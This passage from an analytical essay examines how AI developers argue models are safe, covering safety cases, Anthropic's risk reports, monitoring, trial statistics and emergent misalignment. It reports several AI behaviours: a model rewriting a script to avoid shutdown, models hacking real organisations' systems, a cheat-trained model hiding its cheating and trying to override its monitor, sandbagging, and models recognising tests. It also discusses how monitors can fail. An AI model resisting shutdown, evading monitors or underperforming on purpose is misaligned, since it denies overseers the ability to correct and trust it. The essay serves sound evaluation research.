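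Including manipulation and loss of control among the tested risks also produced useful results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than its predecessor, but clearly less often than the other models compared. It rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

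Guardrails also helped against misuse. Attackers who adapted their methods lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities can still be risky to release, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails off.

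## What evidence can show that a model is below the threshold?

Concordia AI's scores for DeepSeek's model describe what happened in Concordia's tests. A developer that claims its model is below a risk threshold also has to explain why test scores predict what will happen in use. Engineers in older industries set out that explanation in a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and specialists now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case makes a claim, offers evidence for it, and gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the coding agent, the parts might be:

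- **Claim:** with the approval step on, the agent destroys files in no more than one task in 40,000.
- **Evidence:** it completed 120,000 trial tasks without a loss.
- **Argument:** the trial tasks were like the customer's real work, and the agent behaves the same way in both.

A critic can accept the evidence but reject the argument, for example because the trial used small, tidy projects and the customer's projects are large and old.

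AI developers adopted the method recently. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman described the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage as the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three specialists in safety assurance, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Some safety cases, it says, lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It cites a published example that offers evidence that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. If that evidence were a set of failed hacking exercises, a reader would still need to know why a model that fails those exercises couldn't succeed at a different attack.

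They also object that the work starts too late. Most safety cases for AI begin once the model exists, and they conclude that it is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until the product goes out of use. For an AI model, an early entry might record a decision to change the training so that the model learns less about biological weapons. Without such a record, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

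Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The assurance specialists reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

The comparison with older industries has limits, because AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it and so have to rely more on tests. Records of training are still valuable. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that grading during training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which weakens any conclusion drawn from that reasoning. Someone who read only the release tests wouldn't know about this pressure.

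### How Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough

The August report makes its case on misaligned models in eight claims, most of which have subclaims. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff use.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The definition covers scheming that leaves no visible trace, so reading what a model wrote isn't enough on its own to rule out misalignment. thezvi likes the definition but would add the condition that the reasonable person also finds the computation unjustified, because in some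 situations every option breaks some rule.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds:

- **Known:** Anthropic has reason to think that it exists.
- **Unknown and pervasive:** it would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs.
- **Unknown and context-dependent:** it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss, such as when a model believes that nobody will review its code.

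For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that it occurs, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

Risk = Σ (chance × harm × share not prevented)

Anthropic doesn't put numbers into this formula. The numbers in the table are invented, though they roughly follow its verbal claims.

| Kind of misalignment | What Anthropic claims | Chance | Harm per year | Share not prevented | Expected harm per year |
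|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | It does little harm, and safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe | 100% | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Unknown and pervasive | It is very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | 50% | $50 million |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Its expected harm is low, and safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe | 5% | $2 billion | 20% | $20 million |
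| Total | | | | | $71 million |

Unknown pervasive misalignment accounts for about 70% of the total, although it is the least likely kind. The chance that it exists matters most to the result. If safeguards against it failed completely, its expected harm would only double, because they already miss half, but if the chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, its expected harm would rise tenfold, to $500 million. The figure for harm could be just as wrong, but Anthropic's case depends mainly on this kind of misalignment being very unlikely, and Anthropic makes no separate claim about how much harm it would do.

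thezvi's doubt that anyone could calculate such a total is fair, but the formula does help a critic see where a missing measurement matters. Better data on known misalignment would hardly change the total in this example.

### The claim that supports the others

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the checks that would reveal misbehaviour. According to thezvi's summary of the evidence, tests show that the models are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at keeping relevant thoughts out of the reasoning they do write, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when they are unlikely to be caught.

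Most of the other claims depend on this one because they treat a clean record as evidence that a model is well behaved. If a plotting model would leave visible traces 95% of the time, a clean record lowers the estimated probability of plotting from 10% to about 0.6%. If it could usually hide those traces, a clean record would be weak evidence, just as passing a test is weak evidence when a scheming model can recognise the test.

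Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. The invented numbers show how much that could matter. A model that can hide is more likely to have misalignment that nobody has found, and its safeguards are less likely to work, so several factors get worse together:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm per year | Share not prevented | Expected harm per year |
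|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% | $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 20% | $2 billion | 80% | $320 million |
| Total | | | | $1.325 billion |

The total is almost 19 times the earlier one. If there is a 10% chance that this table is right and a 90% chance that the first one is, the expected harm is about $196 million, and two-thirds of it comes from the 10% case. An analyst who estimated each factor separately, assuming the model can't hide, would get $71 million and miss most of the risk.

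A model that can hide its abilities might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, when tested for covert capabilities. Anthropic therefore needs some reason to trust the test that doesn't depend on its result. Earlier models provide some evidence, because if a weaker model could not hide its abilities, it would be surprising for a slightly more capable one to be very good at it. But Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

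### Why the rating rose

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", and by August the rating was "low".

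Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was less certain of its claims but did not say that its main argument had failed. It thought the claims would "likely still support" a rating of "very low", The Next Web reports.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been connected to the open internet by mistake, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth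 in transcripts that search had missed. This incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

None of the four incidents was a catastrophe, but they are evidence about how well Anthropic notices its models' misbehaviour. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. The earliest of the other three went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. If less severe misbehaviour can stay hidden for that long, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is weaker evidence that it is unlikely. The incidents therefore justified a higher rating even though no step in Anthropic's formula deals with hacking.

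thezvi finds another reason why "very low" would have been hard to defend. Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a flaw that an intruder plants during training, is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating has to be at least "low" as well. thezvi would lean towards "medium", but Anthropic hasn't strictly defined any of these words. If "low" meant less than a 1% yearly chance of a given harm, outsiders could argue about whether the evidence supported it. Without a definition, two people can agree on all the evidence and still choose different words.

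Anthropic also retrospectively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", as thezvi points out. The change appears in the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed that its filters had not run on contractors' chats. A developer can reason carefully from what it knows about its safeguards and still be wrong because one of them was not running.

### Do honest mistakes count?

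The February and August ratings cover different risks. In February, Anthropic included sabotage by a model that altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and also mentioned "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The August threat model explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi. The new definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, because a reasonable person wouldn't call them unethical.

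Suppose an AI agent misreads a file name and deletes the failed runs from a safety experiment. The remaining results look excellent, and the company releases a dangerous model. The February threat model includes harm from mistakes like this, but the August one doesn't. Since including it could only increase the August estimate, Anthropic's estimate would probably have risen by more than the step from "very low" to "low" if the scope had stayed the same.

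Developers can reasonably separate mistakes from misalignment. A model that makes honest mistakes isn't trying to hide them, so ordinary code review and repeated experiments should catch many of them. Mistakes also become less common as models improve, whereas a misaligned model may become more dangerous. But a developer that moves mistakes out of one threat model needs to put them in another, or its reports will no longer cover them.

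Nate Soares, whom thezvi cites, points out that a well-meaning AI could also produce a misaligned one by being careless when it trains a new model or starts up other agents. thezvi adds that recent failures at OpenAI, which led to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, mostly involved incidental harm, including accidental damage to the process that trains models. thezvi considers this clearly misalignment in a high-stakes setting, although much of it fits poorly with a threat model about deliberate harm.

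Some cases are hard to place on either side. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. If the model weighed the evidence fairly and got it wrong, it made an honest mistake. If it reached that conclusion because that conclusion let it finish its task, as researchers suspect of its behaviour in the AISI test, many people would find the reasoning objectionable. Classifying the incident requires knowing why the model reached its conclusion, and no one can yet determine that reliably from a model's internals.

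### Other objections to the August argument

Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that weakens safety research, plants flaws in code or copies itself to outside computers. Its seventh claim is that this list is sufficient. It bases this claim largely on its staff having thought hard and found no other serious pathway. thezvi objects that defending against these eight dangers is little evidence of safety against a ninth, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. A fairer test would have one team write new attack scenarios and keep them secret until another team had finished the defences.

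thezvi also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. The context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it finally has enough power to gain a lot from misbehaving. A person planning a coup behaves normally until the day it might succeed. Rare conditions reduce the number of chances to do harm, but they may be the conditions in which one act does the most.

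The sixth claim, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment, seems the weakest. If a model were misaligned across most of its work and nobody had noticed, the safeguards that depend on detecting misalignment would already have failed. Limits on what the model can access might still work. Anthropic's claim is fairly modest, and "somewhat likely" is consistent with the 50% in the invented table.

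Anthropic concedes in the report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. thezvi complains that Anthropic leaves its conclusions unchanged despite these concessions. This is partly unfair, since Anthropic raised the overall rating because of uncertainty. But the report doesn't show how likely the first claim's failure would have to be before "low" became the wrong rating, which would be the most useful thing for a critic to know.

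Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and printed the review in the report. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training might have shaped the model to do well on the alignment assessment itself. A model can find real faults in an argument about its own safety, and those faults are worth fixing even if the model can't be trusted. Its approval would be much weaker evidence of safety, because a scheming model would approve too.

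Outside reviewers have stronger reasons to be critical, but what they can check depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only the report can test whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but not whether the underlying transcripts support those premises. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed.

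### What monitoring adds

Anthropic also monitors what its models do inside the company. Other AI models read records of much of this work, mostly after the fact, and people examine the cases that look most worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that the coverage has gaps.

The argument for relying on incomplete monitoring is that most routes to catastrophe would take a model many attempts. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic would then know something was wrong and could act before the harm became severe.

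That calculation assumes that the monitors miss attempts at random. If they always miss the same kind of attempt, Anthropic is no more likely to detect ten attempts of that kind than one. The argument also doesn't work for an irreversible act that has to succeed only once, such as a model copying itself to computers that its developer can't find. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain such threats. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably do so with future models.

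Monitoring does have one advantage over testing. It observes real work, so it can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show when it classifies a task as a test.

### A conclusion that was right for the wrong reasons

The February report's section on automated research shows that a safety case can have a true conclusion but poor evidence. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a small survey of staff about their use of the model.

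In a May 2026 review, METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR argued that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions offered too few answer levels, and their framing could have affected the replies. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

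One answer can matter a lot in a survey of this size. Suppose 16 randomly chosen employees answer a yes-or-no question about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all say no. With 95% confidence, the share of all employees who would say yes is below about 17%. If one of the 16 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, counting that answer would raise the upper limit to about 26%.

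A larger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't correct an error the employees share. If nearly everyone at a company underestimates how much its models help them, surveying 1,000 of them would still produce an underestimate. METR therefore also asked for other kinds of evidence, including earlier signs of progress.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It still found the support inadequate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which it wrote in response to Anthropic's planned changes.

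A report's method can deserve criticism even when its conclusion was correct, because the developer will use the same method on its next model, and "very low" could be wrong for that one. Developers also can't use evidence from months of public use to decide whether to release a model, because that evidence doesn't exist yet.

### How many trials would be enough?

A developer might try to avoid these arguments by running very many tests. By the rule used for the coding agent, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

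| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

To be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 4.6 million trials without a failure. A test planned in advance to allow one failure would need about 4.7 million trials for 95% confidence.

A large company could run three million trials. If each takes half an hour, 10,000 copies of a model could finish them in about six days. It is much harder to write three million tasks that are realistic and different from one another, and to check that nothing went wrong in any of them. A developer could instead run 300 tasks 10,000 times each. But if the model always fails on some kinds of task and never on others, the repetitions add no information, and a result with no failures shows only that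 the model fails on fewer than about 1% of tasks.

A smaller test could easily have missed the hacking incidents. Three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts is roughly one in 47,000. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 similar runs would have had only a 19% chance of including even one incident. The rate is uncertain, because the first search missed some transcripts and some of the runs it covered may not have reached the internet. Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts in the later scan would give a far lower rate, but a misleading one, since most of those transcripts came from situations where no such break-in was possible.

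Testers can save effort by looking for failures deliberately instead of sampling tasks at random. Finding a failure proves there is a problem. If the search finds none, someone has to argue that it was good enough. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the testers didn't draw their trials from ordinary use. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that there may be too many possible inputs for such a search to find every catastrophic behaviour.

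### When the model recognises the test

The 3/*n* rule is also valid only if the model behaves in the trial as it will in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises all but one test in 10,000. In three million trials, testers should expect 0.3 failures and have a 74% chance of seeing none. If they see none, they would report a failure rate below one in a million, although the real rate is a thousand times higher.

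More generally, if such a model recognises a share *r* of tests, only the remaining 1 − *r* reveal anything about its real behaviour. The upper limit on the real failure rate then becomes:

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 30 million trials instead of three million. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The testers would also have to know what share of tests the model recognises, and a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

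An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows that a model can change its behaviour in this way. As thezvi describes it, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, and then gave it coding tasks that encourage cheating. When the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the testers wanted it to hold back. The same change in wording made no significant difference to the model before this training. When researchers told the trained model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or to override its monitor.

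Researchers deliberately trained this model to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models behave better in tests. The test also stated its purpose, which most tests don't. But the experiment does show that the wording caused the difference in behavior, because nothing else changed. It also suggests that the training that made the model cheat more also taught it to notice when it was being graded.

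The four hacking incidents may show the opposite effect, with models taking more liberties because they believed they were in a simulation. This effect would make a test overstate how dangerous a model is in ordinary work. Such a result still matters, because a model may wrongly conclude that its ordinary work is a simulation too.

In 89% of runs in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were fabricated. If a model recognised tests that often and behaved well only in those it recognised, each clean trial would provide about a ninth of the evidence that the 3/*n* rule assumes. Astra didn't behave well in those simulations, so the calculation only illustrates how much misbehaviour such a recognition rate could hide.

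Developers can look for evidence that depends less on a model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models to check whether its methods can find the resulting flaws. Success is encouraging, but flaws that researchers plant may be cruder than ones that arise naturally. Anthropic concludes from this work only that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", though it reaches "very unlikely" by combining all its evidence.

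A developer can also introduce a model gradually. According to thezvi, Anthropic first used Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls before allowing wider use. Real work contains no signs of a test for the model to detect, and a million closely watched tasks without a failure would put the rate of noticeable failures below about three in a million. That figure would apply only to the kind of work the model did there. If the model had never handled a power company's control systems, for example, people would still need separate evidence to call it safe for that job.

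## Can a system be safe overall while unsafe in some respect?

A developer that tests its model for ten harms ends up with ten verdicts, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs a single answer. People who call a system "safe overall" may be combining the verdicts by different rules:

- Separate limits: every risk is below its own limit.
- One total: the risks together are below a single limit, whatever the mix.
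- Gravest first: the worst risks are below their limits, and somebody judges the rest apart.

The table gives invented yearly chances of a serious incident for three versions of a hospital assistant. The gravest-first rule here treats loss of control, biological misuse and cyberattack as the worst risks.

| | Limit | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
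| Biological misuse | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Cyberattack | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Fraud | 2% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Discrimination | 2% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Sum | 4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Separate limits | | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| One total | | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gravest first | | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Version A is within every limit, but four of its risks are so close to their limits that the sum is too high. Version C has by far the lowest sum, yet its risk of loss of control is twice the limit. The sum doesn't show this because it counts a fraud the same as a loss of control. The hospital could give the worse harm more weight, but then it would have to decide how many frauds equal one loss of control.

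Version B passes under the gravest-first rule even though it discriminates more often than the hospital allows. The rule is reasonable if the person who judges the remaining harms can also stop the purchase. Otherwise, judging those harms separately amounts to ignoring them. Developers' frameworks mostly follow this rule, setting thresholds for a few grave harms and leaving the rest to other teams or laws.

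Each version passes at least one rule, so a seller who may pick the rule after seeing the scores can call all three safe.

### How overlapping risks combine

Adding up yearly chances gives the average number of incidents a year, which isn't quite the chance of having at least one. Suppose a system carries five risks of 1% each. If they are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If no two can happen in the same year, it is 5%. If all five always happen together, it is only 1%. In general:

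largest single risk ≤ chance of at least one incident ≤ sum of the risks

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a stolen password causes all five incidents at once, and each incident also has an independent 0.5% chance of happening for other reasons. The risk of each incident is still about 1%, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%.

A developer that doesn't know how its risks overlap can keep their sum below the limit. To stay under 3% in total, it could keep each of the five risks under 0.6%. This works however the risks overlap, though it may be stricter than necessary.

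When risks overlap, incidents happen in fewer years but do more damage in those years. Suppose each of five risks has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year. One incident costs $1 billion, but five at once cost $20 billion because the same engineers and police have to deal with all of them. If the risks are independent, they cost about $50 million a year on average. If they always strike together, they cost $200 million, even though the chance of any incident is only about a fifth as high. The system with the higher average cost would therefore find it easier to meet a limit on the chance of an incident.

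### Why one fault need not make a system unsafe

Adults buy aspirin as a safe painkiller, although doctors advise against giving it to most children because of a rare but dangerous illness. People don't find this contradictory, because the packet states who should take it and how much. Similarly, a car with excellent brakes is safe to drive even if thieves can easily open its lock. Guide 51's definition of safety allows this, since it depends on whether each risk is tolerable in a given context.

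An AI system can likewise pose one risk without posing another. A model with no inclination to seize control might help a poisoner who asks for it. Another might refuse to help poisoners but still copy itself to a rented server when its developer tries to replace it.

Developers' own results show models getting better in one respect and worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was harder to jailbreak (trick into answering forbidden requests). In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it also received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it was harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 resisted prompt injection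 better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside test, but was less honest under pressure than other recent ones.

The comparison with ordinary products has limits. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed policies don't address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI. One of those realities is that a model, unlike aspirin in a laboratory cupboard, can do damage before anyone sells it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). A claim that a model is safe for its stated use doesn't cover the harm it could do before anyone puts it to that use.

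### When one fault affects the others

Aspirin is dangerous for children, but that gives adults little reason to avoid it. An AI model's faults may be more closely connected to one another, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

A narrow fault in a model can spread to broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

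Later work found the effect with other models and other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it answered, in two different ways:

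| | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risky training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After the risky training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| After the first repair | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| After the second repair | 74.6% | 20.8% |

After either repair, the model scored higher for honesty than it had before the risky training, but it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. A test of honesty alone would have made the repaired model look better than the original. A fault can therefore spread widely from one cause and still persist after a developer fixes its most visible symptom.

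These results may not generalise far, because the researchers deliberately trained on bad examples and most of the models' answers stayed normal. In another version of the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and the misalignment did not appear. This suggests that a fault spreads when training teaches something like bad intent, and that an ordinary weakness need not spread. For example, being poor at spotting fake invoices doesn't by itself make a model more likely to scheme.

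In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment spread to some questions much more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This is mildly encouraging because it might help testers learn where to look. But when the researchers varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

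One fault can also weaken the evidence that a system is safe in other respects, because several conclusions can depend on the model being unable to hide misbehaviour, as most of Anthropic's did in August. Astra's lower monitorability weakens the case for some of its good results, since OpenAI found that the model could underperform on tests without being detected when instructed to. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do.

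One harm can weaken a society's defences against another. Suppose a biological attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people if hospitals were working normally, or 30,000 if a cyberattack had shut down their computers. If hospitals always worked normally, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. If a tenth of biological attacks happened to coincide with a shutdown, it would be 120. If one group used the same AI model for both attacks and timed them together, it would be 300. The team that assesses biological weapons and the team that assesses cyberattacks could each assess their own risk well and still miss the increase from 100 to 300.

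Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating harms works the same way over a longer period. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* adds that some conditions, including how little people understand the technology, make misuse, malfunctions and systemic harms worse at once. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are, so they justify testing for combinations but not yet multiplying every estimate by three.

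The last argument against "safe overall" is that people may understand it differently. A parent may take a "safe" chatbot to be one that won't encourage self-harm, while a bank takes it to be one that won't leak account numbers, and the developer might mean neither. When Anthropic explained in June 2026 that it had tuned its filters conservatively to release Claude Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", it was discussing filters against misuse in areas like cybersecurity. A reader could easily think "safely" covered more than that, although it would take a survey to show how many do. The aspirin packet avoids this problem by stating the uses, which is a good reason to do the same for AI instead of giving up the word "safe".

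### Does safety belong to the model at all?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people in AI usually assume, without noticing it, that safety is a property of the model. On that assumption, companies spend heavily on attacking their own models before release, researchers try to fix fragile alignment methods, and policymakers look for the amount of training compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, summarised the essay as arguing that this assumption limits current safety efforts. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

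Phishing shows why a system might be safe overall while unsafe in some respect. A company and a fraudster could each ask a model for the same friendly message telling customers to click a link and confirm their details. The harm depends on where the link leads, which the model can't see. Training the model to refuse would stop both of them, but an email provider that checks the link can stop the fraudster without stopping the company.

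*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, takes the idea further with an app that identifies pictures of hot dogs. The post argues that a superintelligent model inside the app would pose no special danger there, because the app can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This is convincing for the app, but few of the systems people worry about are so limited. Customers pay for coding agents because they can do many different things, and each extra thing an agent can do weakens the protection. The argument also assumes that the system does limit the model, but the Hugging Face incident began in a test environment that OpenAI's models were not supposed to leave.

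*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that it makes sense to address some risks in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. That seems right, and the type of risk helps determine where to act. The case for looking beyond the model is strongest for misuse, because the danger depends on a person's purpose. It is weaker for scheming, because a hidden goal is in the weights and is present in any system that uses them. It is weakest for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove every filter, leaving only what the developer trained into the model.

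### One model, two products

According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic makes it available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those subjects have to apply to use it.

It is therefore impossible to say how likely "the model" is to help a criminal without saying which product one means. Here is a simplified calculation with invented numbers, in which 10 million people use the public version, 1 in 10,000 of them tries to build a weapon or attack a network, and vetting lets only one such person through:

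| Who gets the model | People who try | Share that filters stop | People who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with strong filters | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Vetted organisations, without those filters | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Everyone, without those filters | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

The number of people who misuse the same model can vary widely depending on who has access to it. A less filtered product can even carry less risk than a filtered one if its users are vetted well enough. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse.

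Other risks are the same for both products. If someone stole the weights, neither the filters nor the vetting would apply. A tendency to deceive would also be present in both, although Fable's filters might block some of the results. Anthropic's report on version 5.1 sensibly states which configuration each test used. Anthropic tested the version without safeguards to find out what the model could do, and the filtered version to find out what the public would get.

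In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reaches different verdicts on different risks of version 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is "low". But he rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. These judgments are all about the weights, so changing the filters wouldn't settle the disagreement.

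### What the release of GPT-6.2 Astra asserted

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had given the model its top rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had also rated the model "High" for biological and chemical weapons and, for the first time in a model released outside the company, "High" for AI self-improvement.

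It sounds odd to release a model rated "Critical". But the rating describes what the model can do, not how much harm OpenAI expects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, gives two ways for a model to reach it:

- It finds unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
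- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met this standard but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under the company's framework. This claim about residual risk covers both criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. OpenAI reported applying its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra.

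Of the five blanks in a safety claim, the object here is the model together with OpenAI's filters and monitors, not the bare weights. The conditions are use through OpenAI's products. The harms are the severe ones that the framework tracks, which exclude lost jobs, manipulation and ordinary fraud. The level is "sufficiently", with no number, and OpenAI states no degree of confidence. In releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI therefore asserted that it found the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable by its own standard. It did not assert that the model was safe in every respect, or even that its hacking ability was harmless.

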